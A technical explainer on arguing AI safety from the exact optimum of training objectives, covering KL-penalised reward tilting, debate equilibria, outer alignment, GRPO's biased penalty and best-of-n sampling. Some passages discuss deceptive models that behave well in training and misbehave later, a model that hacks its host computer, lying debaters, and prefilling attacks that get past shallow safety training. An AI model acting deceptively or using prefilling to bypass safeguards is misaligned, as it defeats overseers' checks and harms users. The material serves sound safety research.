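# The exact optimum of alignment training objectives as a safety argument

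## What is a safety argument from the exact optimum?

A safety argument from the exact optimum is an argument that an AI system will behave well, based on its training objective. Its proponents first work out, usually on paper, which behaviour would score best on that objective if data, computing power and model size were unlimited. They then show that this behaviour has a desirable property, such as honesty or a willingness to accept correction. If training pushes the real system towards the best score, the system should come to have that property too, at least roughly.

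Testing examines one finished system on a sample of inputs. An argument from the optimum could in principle cover inputs that nobody thought to test, and it should get stronger as training methods improve, because better methods get closer to the optimum. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) call this kind of reasoning an "asymptotic guarantee" and mention "incentives argument" as another name for it. They want to use it inside a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting.

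### Policies, rewards and the best possible score

A policy assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. For a language model, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ with $y$. Developers usually begin alignment with a model that already writes fluently and follows instructions. This starting model is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They also need a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good answer $y$ is. The reward often comes from a second model trained on human comparisons between answers.

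The training objective combines these into one quantity for training to push up. (Some authors prefer a loss, which training pushes down. Nothing turns on the difference.) *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective for language models as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right]$$

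where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the prompts come from and $\beta$ sets the weight of a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is there because learned rewards contain errors. Without it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, training can collapse onto a few high-scoring responses that exploit those errors.

KL divergence, the measure inside the penalty, is

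$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, an honest "I don't know" and a confident guess. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and a trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping the two policies gives 0.51, so KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, depends on the order. It is zero only when the two policies are equal. If the reference policy never guessed, any policy that sometimes guessed would have an infinite divergence from it.

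An exact optimum is a policy that no other policy beats on the objective. It may not be the policy one would guess. Suppose the honest answer earns a reward of 1, the guess earns 0, and $\beta$ is 1. Staying at the reference policy scores 0.5. Answering honestly every time earns the full reward but incurs a penalty of ln 2, so it scores 0.31. Answering honestly 90% of the time scores 0.53. The best possible score is 0.62, achieved by a policy that answers honestly about 73% of the time, so the optimum only shifts the reference policy part of the way towards the better answer.

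The 0.9 policy therefore has an optimality gap of 0.09, the difference between the best score and its own. It is also more honest than the optimum, so closing the gap would make it less honest. Getting closer to the optimum helps only if the optimum has enough of the desired property.

The objective is also an average over the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$. A policy's behaviour on a prompt that $\mathcal{D}$ never produces has no effect on its score, so every behaviour on such a prompt is optimal.

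### When the objective is a game

Some training schemes set models against each other. One model might argue for an answer while another looks for the flaw in it. Each model's best policy then depends on what the other does, so an equilibrium has to replace the optimum. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) includes a small game that shows why the choice of equilibrium matters. The row player picks U or D, the column player picks L or R, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

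| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

U is a dominant strategy for the row player, meaning that it is best whatever the column player does. Its payoff is 1 instead of 0 against L, and 3 instead of 2 against R. The column player can see this and plays L, the best reply to U, so they end at (U, L) with a payoff of 1 each. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only its own.

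If the row player commits to D before the column player chooses, the column player does best with R, and the row player gets 2 instead of 1. That outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to the strategy that is best for it, given the follower's best response. The commitment has to be binding, because a row player who only announced D would gain by switching back to U, and the column player would expect the switch.

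The leader can do even better by committing to randomize between U and D. Playing U with probability 0.49 and D with probability 0.51 still makes R the follower's best reply, and gives the leader 2.49 on average. The most the leader can get is 2.5, by playing U and D with equal probability. The follower is then indifferent between L and R, so the leader gets 2.5 only if the follower chooses R. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria of Large General-Sum Games* (2019) adopts the usual convention that an indifferent follower picks whichever action is best for the leader.

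The payoffs in the table stayed the same while the order of moves and the power to commit changed. A proof that equilibrium play is honest therefore holds for the order of moves it assumes, and a developer who trains the players in a different order can't assume it applies. The order matters less in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Conitzer notes that in these games the leader's best lotteries are the same as its Nash strategies.

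### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. These policies, and no others, solve the training objective exactly (or are the equilibria of the training game).
2. Every one of them has the safety property.
3. Training produces a policy that comes near one of them.
4. The property survives the remaining distance, and it holds in deployment.

Mathematical proof can establish what the solutions are and whether they are safe, and it remains valid for new models. Determining how close a training run came to a solution, and what situations the system encounters in use, mostly requires evidence about the particular system. The second premise must cover every optimal policy because, if an objective has ten and one of them lies, the objective scores the lying policy as highly as the other nine.

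John Wentworth's 2020 post *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* gives a shorter version of this reasoning. If training yields a policy that acts against its designers' goals, either the policy is optimal for the objective and the objective was wrong, or the policy isn't optimal and the optimiser fell short. Critics in the comments replied that this blames the objective for every failure after deployment. Wentworth then restated the claim to say that a good objective, full optimisation and no generalisation error together imply an aligned system.

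One of the commenters gave an example that shows why generalisation must be treated separately. A designer wants a program that finds the exit of a maze, and in all the training mazes the exit door happens to be red. A reward for reaching red objects is the wrong reward, since it fails in any maze with a blue door. A reward for reaching the exit is right, but a program that heads for red objects still gets a perfect score in training. In that case the fault is in the data, which include no maze where the exit door isn't red.

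Buhl and colleagues divide the ground a little differently. Their sketch concerns debate, a method in which two AI systems argue before a judge, and a developer who used it would have to defend four claims:

- training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game;
- in any such equilibrium the system errs in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases;
- continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from drifting past $\varepsilon$;
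- errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues' error bound applies to approximate equilibria, and they never claim that the system reaches the exact solution. The bound therefore already includes the step from "the optimum is safe" to "a policy near the optimum is safe". This requires a stronger theorem, but a more useful one. They also spell out how many mistakes the setting can tolerate, which "holds in deployment" leaves vague.

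The claim that the solutions are safe is easily confused with the claim that training finds them. *AI safety via debate* (2018), which proposed debate as a training method, separates the two. Even if Nash equilibria in debate give aligned systems, gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks, might not reach them. The paper describes a cycle that would keep the debaters from staying at an equilibrium, even if the equilibrium itself is safe. Both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while.

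Developers could rely on such an argument to varying degrees. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers the related case of showing that training gives a system no incentive to acquire harmful instrumental goals (goals pursued as a means to something else). According to the paper, showing this could raise confidence considerably and reduce reliance on other arguments, but might not be a complete safety case by itself.

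### "Outer aligned at optimum"

In 2020, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger named the second premise. He called a loss function "outer aligned at optimum" when every model that achieves the best possible loss shares our goals, at least in the sense of trying to do what we want. "Every model" here means every function from inputs to outputs, whether or not a real network could compute it. "Outer" means that the question is about the objective, not the goal a trained model ends up with. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) states the question more plainly: if we actually got a model that was trying to optimise the given loss or reward, would we like that model?

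Hubinger argued that the optimum matters even though no practical training run reaches a perfect loss. His argument drew on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise it hard. A loss that works for today's models may fail when stronger models optimise it further. If the optimum is known to be good, the loss at least does not fail at that limit, though Hubinger granted that things can still go wrong on the way there.

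Later that year Hubinger restated the definition in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. An objective is outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are aligned in intent. Hubinger explains in a footnote that such a model must have optimal loss on every data point it ever encounters. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and collecting reward, the model must follow the optimal policy in the environment it actually experiences.

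"Ever encounters" includes deployment, so by Hubinger's standard a model is not optimal if it behaves well in training only so that it can misbehave later. Such a deceptive model has to misbehave on some input, and it loses score there, so its existence is a failure of training. Wentworth measured optimality only on the training environment, where the same model can be optimal, and so blamed the objective. Both were describing the same danger, but which premise it breaks depends on which data "optimum" refers to, so anyone who uses the argument has to specify the data in advance.

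The definition drew an objection about side effects. For any optimal model, there could be a second one that returns the same outputs but also hacks the computer it runs on. A loss that depends only on outputs gives both models the same value, so both are optimal, and no such loss is outer aligned at optimum. When a commenter raised a version of this objection under Wentworth's post, Hubinger replied that one can simply define the model's output to include such side effects.

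That fixes the definition, but the objective must now score effects that no ordinary loss function measures, and a policy with that much influence might get its best score by arranging to receive easy inputs. The other option is to accept the narrow reading. Lukas Finnveden, who defends prediction as an aligned objective in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, observes that the definition specifies only input-output behaviour. On that reading, a theorem about the probabilities of answers covers only those answers, and the developer needs separate evidence, such as a secure sandbox, for everything else the computer does.

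In the comments on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Richard Ngo pointed out that a model only ever encounters finitely many data points, so a model that memorises the answers to all of them is optimal. He suggested that the definition should instead cover every point the model *could* encounter. Hubinger declined the change, saying that this condition is stronger than necessary and harder to define, since it depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. He thought it was enough for the model to give the optimal answer to every input it is actually given. Another commenter objected that memorisation still gets a perfect loss, even though a memoriser doesn't seem to be trying to do what anyone wants, so if a memoriser never counts as aligned, no objective is outer aligned.

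The objection is to the word "trying". A lookup table that holds an honest answer to every question it will ever receive gives honest answers, whatever its intentions, so the objection does little to weaken an argument about behaviour. The problem is serious if the data are only the training data, because a table that is right on the training set and arbitrary everywhere else is then an exact optimum. Reaching the optimum therefore doesn't guarantee honest answers in deployment.

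Unlimited data would not entirely solve this problem, as Wentworth argued in the exchange with Hubinger. Hubinger held that in supervised learning, where each example comes with a correct label, a perfect loss requires the right answer on every data point, however rare. Wentworth replied that this works only if identical inputs always have identical labels. A medical scan doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the patient has cancer, so with enough data the same image would appear with both labels. Suppose that 30% of patients with a certain image have cancer in the training data, but 60% do in the clinic that uses the system. If the system has to choose one label, the best answer is "no cancer" in training and "cancer" in the clinic. An optimum always depends on the distribution as well as the loss, and Finnveden concedes in his post that the distribution is often hard to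 specify.

A later review of Hubinger's clarification found the definitions confusing for a more basic reason, which is that they rely on the goal that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (inferring an objective from behaviour) would recover, and it is far from clear what "perfect" means there. The reviewer wanted mathematical notation and at least a toy model with precise concepts. For a specific objective, one can often supply both by replacing "trying to do what we want" with a checkable property, such as the probability of a false answer.

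Alex Turner objected to a three-step strategy, which CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) summarises as capturing what we want in a loss function to a very high degree, training the AI on that loss, and getting the AI to care exclusively about optimising it. He argued that each step contains either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. An argument from the exact optimum doesn't need the last step, because it concerns what the policy does rather than what the system cares about. It still needs the first step, but the loss has to capture only the safety property in question, which may be much less than everything we want.

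## Which policy exactly solves reward maximisation with a KL penalty?

The exact solution to reward maximisation with a KL penalty is the reward-tilted policy, $\pi^*$. It is calculated by multiplying each answer's probability under the reference policy by exp(reward/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. In the earlier example, the multiplier was $e$ for the honest "I don't know" and 1 for the confident guess, so the honest answer got a probability of $e/(e+1)$, or 73%.

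An unrestricted policy can choose its answers to each prompt separately, so one can solve the objective a prompt at a time. With the prompt fixed and left out of the notation, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

and its solution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

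### Why this is the optimum

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a proof that takes only a few lines. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.) Since $r(y) = \beta \ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can go inside the logarithm of the KL penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}.$$

The numerator is just $Z\,\pi^*(y)$. Substituting that and splitting the logarithm gives

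$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ scores $\beta \ln Z$ and every other policy scores lower by exactly $\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$.

The second premise of the safety argument is easier to check because the optimal policy is unique on prompts from the training distribution.

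The proof divides by $Z$, so $Z$ must be finite. It always is if answers have a maximum length, because there are then finitely many possible answers. If length is unlimited, an upper bound on the reward is enough, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) assumes one. That paper derives the same formula using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one, and gets uniqueness from the objective's strict concavity. Without an upper bound on the reward, there may be no optimum. Suppose the reference policy writes an answer of $k$ words with probability $2^{-k}$, and the reward is $k$. At β = 1 the terms of $Z$ are $(e/2)^k$, which grow with $k$, and a policy can always raise its score by shifting towards longer answers. At β = 2 the terms are $(\sqrt{e}/2)^k$, which have a finite sum, so $\pi^*$ exists.

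### An example with three answers

Suppose the reference policy gives a helpful answer with probability 0.60, a bland one with probability 0.39 and a harmful one with probability 0.01. Their rewards are 1, 0.5 and −1. At β = 0.5 the multipliers are $e^2$, $e^1$ and $e^{-2}$, or about 7.39, 2.72 and 0.135. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 4.433, 1.060 and 0.00135, which sum to $Z$ = 5.495. Dividing each product by $Z$ gives the tilted policy's probabilities, shown in the middle row of the table.

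| | Helpful | Bland | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| $\pi^*$ at β = 5 | 62.5% | 36.8% | 0.70% |
| $\pi^*$ at β = 0.5 | 80.7% | 19.3% | 0.025% |
| $\pi^*$ at β = 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.44% | about 3 in 100 billion |

At β = 0.5, the optimum scores 0.852 and the reference policy scores 0.785. Always giving the helpful answer scores only 0.745, because its KL penalty is larger than the reward it gains over the reference policy.

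The harmful answer's probability falls so quickly because tilting multiplies the reference odds between any two answers by exp(reward difference/β). The helpful answer starts out 60 times as likely as the harmful one, and their rewards differ by 2. At β = 0.5 the odds rise by a factor of $e^4$, to about 3,300 to 1, and at β = 0.1 by a factor of $e^{20}$, to about 29 billion to 1. Only differences in reward affect the odds, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged.

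As β grows, the multipliers all approach 1 and $\pi^*$ approaches the reference policy. As β shrinks towards zero, $\pi^*$ concentrates on the highest-reward answer that the reference policy can give. If several answers tie for the top, they share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities. But with no penalty at all, any policy that gives only top-scoring answers is optimal, however it divides the probability among them, and the reference policy has no influence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it happens even if the reward is perfect.

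For any β above zero and any finite reward, the harmful answer keeps some probability under $\pi^*$. Making a very rare answer rarer gains almost no reward, while the penalty pulls increasingly hard towards restoring it. In the example at β = 0.5, a policy that drops the harmful answer and keeps the other two in the same ratio scores about 0.0001 less than $\pi^*$.

### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a prior belief on new evidence. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence for each answer, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Maximising $J$ is then a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching for the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from it.

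In their appendix, Korbak and colleagues set β to 1 and define an event that has probability $e^{r(y)}$ given text $y$. If $r(y)$ is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the event is that the text is inoffensive, and $\pi^*$ is exactly the distribution of the reference policy's texts given that they are inoffensive. The reward must never be positive, because probabilities can't exceed 1, but any reward with an upper bound can meet this condition after subtracting a constant.

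Subtracting 1 from the rewards in the three-answer example gives 0, −0.5 and −2. At β = 0.5, the event probabilities are 1, 0.37 and 0.018. If we draw answers from the reference policy and keep each one with its event probability, about 74% are kept, and those answers have exactly the distribution $\pi^*$.

On this reading, β sets how many times the evidence is counted. Halving β squares exp(r/β), which is like seeing the same evidence twice, and lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 is like seeing it five times. That would be reasonable for five independent judgements, but r is a single judgement, so any error in it is also counted five times.

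Korbak and colleagues see the main advantage of the Bayesian view as separating the choice of a target distribution from the task of getting a model to match it. Either can fail on its own. The target may not capture what people want, or the network may not get close to the target, and may not even be able to represent it. The second and third premises of the safety argument are that these failures don't happen. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that the Bayesian view doesn't explain why reward has tended to rise with the square root of the KL divergence during training, and that it offers little guidance on how to choose β.

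The optimal policy can be hard to sample from even when its formula is known, because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, while the formula applies to whole answers. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, study the case where the reward is the reference model's own log-probability for the answer. The optimum is then the reference policy raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled. They show that sharpening each token's probabilities in the same way generally gives a different policy. Suppose an answer starts with A or B with equal probability, and that A has one possible continuation while B has ten equally likely ones. At β = 1 the optimum squares the probability of each whole answer, so A gets 0.5², or 0.25, and B gets ten times 0.05², or 0.025. After rescaling, A has 91% of the probability.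 Squaring token by token would leave A and B equally likely, because it uses only the probabilities of the next token.

### GRPO settles on a different policy

A theorem about $\pi^*$ applies to a trained system only if the training algorithm moves the policy towards $\pi^*$. Fan cautions that the algorithms in use optimise surrogates that only approximate $J$. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the usual algorithm for training on human feedback, still aims at $J$ when it subtracts $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each answer's reward, because with fresh samples this gives the correct gradient of the KL penalty.

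Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and used to train its reasoning models, is another matter. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ answers from the current policy and converts their rewards into normalised advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

GRPO raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers that of the others, subject to a penalty for leaving the reference policy. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives GRPO's stationary policies, which are those that further training would leave unchanged. The derivation ignores clipping, which limits how much a single update can change a probability. That seems reasonable here, since clipping has no effect once the policy stops changing.

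They found that the penalty does not do what its designers appear to have intended. For each sampled answer it is

$$D = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} - \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1.$$

If the samples come from $\pi$, the average of $D$ equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, the intended penalty. But the gradient used in training is wrong, because changing $\pi$ changes both the value of $D$ and how often each answer is sampled, and GRPO's penalty accounts only for the first effect. The resulting gradient is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the divergence with its arguments swapped, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the solution.

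With this penalty, every answer that keeps a positive probability must satisfy

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - A(y)/\beta}$$

where $A(y)$ is the expected advantage of $y$ in a group whose other members come from $\pi$. The advantages depend on $\pi$, so this is an equation to solve, not a finished formula. Exponential tilting would have multiplied $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ by an exponential of the reward, while here the multiplier is $1/(1-x)$ with $x = A(y)/\beta$. For small $x$, $1/(1-x)$ and $e^x$ nearly agree. As $x$ approaches 1 the GRPO multiplier goes to infinity, and for very negative $x$ it shrinks much more slowly than the exponential.

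The slow decline matters for rare harmful answers. In the three-answer example, with very large groups and β = 0.1, the solution to Vojnovic and Yun's equation gives the helpful answer a probability of 99.8%, slightly more than the tilted policy does. But it gives the harmful answer about 1 in 93,000, while the tilted policy gives it 3 in 100 billion. Although the harmful answer is some 93 standard deviations worse than average, its probability falls only by a factor of about 900. The two values of β aren't strictly comparable, because GRPO measures rewards in standard deviations. But the gap is even larger when the policies match on the helpful answer, since a tilted policy that gave it 99.8% would give the harmful one less than 1 in a trillion.

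Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. For a question with two possible answers and very large groups, Vojnovic and Yun show that the better answer gets a probability of at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$, whatever positive probability the reference policy gave it. At β = 0.04, the default they cite from a widely used training library, this bound is 99.8%. So if the reference policy gives an answer one time in a million, and its reward is higher by just 0.001, GRPO's stationary policy gives it nearly always. Exponential tilting at the same β would raise its odds by 2.5%. In practice, a training run might never sample such a rare answer, and so might never reach the stationary policy. With groups of two, the advantage depends only on which answer has the higher reward, and the lower bound for fixed rewards is 1 − β, or 96%.

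Two changes restore the standard solution:

- Multiply each penalty term by $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the samples. The penalty then has the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$.
- Subtract the group's mean reward, but don't divide by the standard deviation.

The first change alone restores the exponential form, but the normalised advantages in it still depend on the policy, and Vojnovic and Yun give an example where the solution may not be unique. With both changes, the stationary policy is the reward-tilted one with the reward multiplied by 1 − 1/G, because each answer's own reward is included in the mean.

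DeepSeek has since made the first change. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its report on a later model, credits the correction with removing systematic errors and helping training to converge. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI's InstructGPT used the plain log-ratio as its KL estimate, while DeepSeek's first GRPO model used the expression $D$ above. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) confirms that $D$ gives a biased gradient when it is used in the loss, as in GRPO. It also finds that none of the implementations it examines gives an unbiased gradient for the KL divergence over whole answers when the samples come from an older version of the policy. A developer who relies on a property of $\pi^*$ therefore has to check the code as well as the name of the algorithm.

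*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) mentions that iterative variants of GRPO can also change the reference, using the current policy in its place. This changes the final policy even if the penalty is correct. If each round reached its exact optimum and that optimum became the next reference, $k$ rounds would multiply the original probabilities by exp(kr/β). Five rounds at β = 0.5 would give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1.

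### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling changes a system's answers without training it. The system draws $n$ answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive its exact distribution, assuming finitely many answers with distinct rewards. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single draw has a reward no higher than that of $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that its reward is strictly lower. The best of $n$ draws is no better than $y$ only if all $n$ are no better, so

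$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

In the three-answer example with $n$ = 2, best-of-$n$ returns the harmful answer only if both draws are harmful, which happens 0.01% of the time. It returns the bland answer 0.4² − 0.01², or 16%, of the time, and the helpful one the remaining 84%. The reward-tilted policy at β = 0.41 gives almost the same probabilities. But best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the rewards, while tilting also uses their size. If the harmful answer's reward rose from −1 to 0.4, still just below the bland one's, the best-of-two probabilities would not change, but the tilted policy would give the harmful answer 0.32% of the time instead of 0.01%.

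Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which many papers had stated as its exact value. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 5.9 at $n$ = 1,000 and keeps growing with $n$. The formula is accurate when each answer is so improbable that the $n$ draws are unlikely to contain a repeat. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to cases where different answers can have the same reward, and shows that it becomes an equality when there are infinitely many answers with distinct, continuously distributed rewards. The exact distribution also implies that best-of-n can make no answer more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

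How close best-of-n comes to $\pi^*$ depends on how the rewards are distributed. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, consider rewards that vary continuously, so that two draws never tie. The two policies are then identical if and only if the probability that a draw's reward is at most $l$ has the form

$$P(r \le l) = \exp\!\left(\frac{l-b}{\beta(n-1)}\right) \quad \text{for } l \le b,$$

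where $b$ is the highest possible reward. A language model's answers are discrete, but the match can still be close. For $d$ equally likely answers with rewards of the corresponding shape, the KL divergence between the two policies is roughly $1/(8d^2)$ when $n$ is large.

For long answers, Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove a more general result, assuming that each token depends only on a limited context and that the reward is a sum of local terms. Let $m$ be the answer's length and $\delta$ the KL divergence allowed per token. If $n$ grows as $e^{m\delta}$, the divergence between best-of-n and $\pi^*$, divided by $m$, tends to zero. The total divergence over a whole answer could still grow, but more slowly than the length. The required $n$ is also enormous, at $e^{100}$ for 1,000 tokens and 0.1 nats per token.

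Mroueh gives a bound for finite $n$, with rewards between −M and M, but it is too loose to be useful. It contains the factor $e^{2M/\beta}/\sqrt{n}$, and the theorem makes β depend on $n$ so that the numerator grows faster than the denominator. Even at $n$ = 2, the bound is at least about 0.6 nats, which is more than best-of-two can diverge from the reference policy.

A small modification gives a much better guarantee. In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), the system still draws $n$ answers but picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). For any fixed β, the resulting policy converges to $\pi^*$ as $n$ grows. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of $\pi^*$ from this policy is at most $\sinh^2(1/(2\beta))/n$. Getting this bound below 0.01 nats takes about 140 draws at β = 0.5, but about 550,000 at β = 0.1. In a three-answer example plotted in the paper,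 ordinary best-of-n falls well short of the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence until $n$ reaches about 50. Another option is to draw $n$ from a Poisson distribution, which comes very close to the trade-off that $\pi^*$ achieves, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025).

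## Which safety properties does that policy have when the reward is right?

If the reward ranks the answers to every prompt as the designers would, the reward-tilted policy $\pi^*$ is no more likely than the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to give an answer below any given standard of quality. This is because tilting never lowers the odds of a better answer over a worse one. How much the odds improve depends on the sizes of the reward differences, which a correct ranking does not determine.

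### How far the optimum can move

The optimum never gives an answer that has zero probability under the reference policy, whatever its reward, because zero times any multiplier is still zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes this point about the KL penalty, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) adds that a fixed limit on the KL divergence has the same effect. This rules out any dangerous answer that the starting model can't produce. But language models compute token probabilities with a softmax function, which never gives exactly zero, so every possible text up to the maximum length normally has some probability. The property therefore matters only if the developer blocks some outputs and counts the block as part of the reference policy. It can also do harm, because if the reference policy never refuses a request, the optimum won't either.

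The formula also limits how much any probability can change. Suppose the rewards for a prompt span a range $R$. $Z$ is an average of the multipliers exp(r/β), so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them, and therefore

$$e^{-R/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \;\le\; e^{R/\beta}.$$

In the earlier three-answer example, $R$ is 2. At β = 0.5, no probability can fall by more than a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, and the harmful answer's probability falls by a factor of 41.

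The lower bound is never zero, so harmful answers become rarer under the optimum but don't disappear. If a system received 100 million prompts like the one in the example every day, the optimum would give about 25,000 harmful answers a day at β = 0.5 and about one a year at β = 0.1. A developer can lower β further, but this also magnifies any error in the reward.

Prompts can undo the improvement. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within a particular theoretical framework, that for any behaviour a model has some chance of showing, there are prompts that can trigger it, with a probability that grows with the prompt's length. The tilting formula suggests how this could happen. At β = 0.5, a reward difference of 2 cuts the odds of a harmful answer over a helpful one by a factor of 55, whatever the prompt. If a prompt makes the harmful answer 55 times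 as likely as the helpful one under the reference policy, the two are equally likely under $\pi^*$.

### What the optimum does part-way through an answer

Let $u$ be the opening of an answer and $v$ the rest of it. Dividing the probability of the whole answer by the total probability of all answers that begin with $u$ gives

$$\pi^*(v \mid u) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid u)\, e^{r(uv)/\beta}}{\sum_{v'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(v' \mid u)\, e^{r(uv')/\beta}}.$$

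If every continuation of $u$ earns the same reward, the exponentials cancel, and $\pi^*(v \mid u) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid u)$. So if a harmful opening earns the same low reward however the answer ends, the optimum will rarely write that opening, but given that opening, it continues exactly as the reference model would. This matters because some interfaces allow prefilling, where the user writes the first words of the model's answer.

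Suppose that after a certain harmful opening, the reference policy completes the harmful answer 95% of the time and breaks off to refuse 5% of the time. If both endings have a reward of −1, the optimal policy keeps these probabilities. If breaking off has a reward of 0.5 instead, the optimal policy completes the harmful answer 49% of the time at β = 0.5, and about six times in a million at β = 0.1.

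A reward that matched the designers' judgement would presumably score complete instructions for a crime lower than one sentence of them followed by a refusal. The exact optimum for such a reward favours switching to a refusal after a harmful start. If the reward depends only on whether the answer begins with a refusal, switching later doesn't increase it, so the optimum doesn't favour doing so.

### Why safety training changes mainly the first few tokens

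Real models behave much like the optimum for the cruder reward. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with versions that had no safety training, token by token, on harmful answers to 330 requests. The KL divergence between the two versions was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer made Llama-2-7B-Chat produce harmful content 42% of the time, and prefilling forty raised this to 57%.

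They also found that the first few tokens largely determine whether the model refuses. Before alignment training, the Llama model gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but only 2% when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model pretrained on a lot of text already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so alignment training only has to make the model begin one.

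Young (2026) argues in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that this shallowness is optimal for the usual objective. Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest number of tokens that fully determines how harmful an answer is, and proves that the gradient of expected harm is zero at every later position. The cancellation above gives the same result for the exact optimum. But if any endings after a harmful opening are less harmful than others, the horizon hasn't been reached, and the exact optimum departs from the reference policy there.

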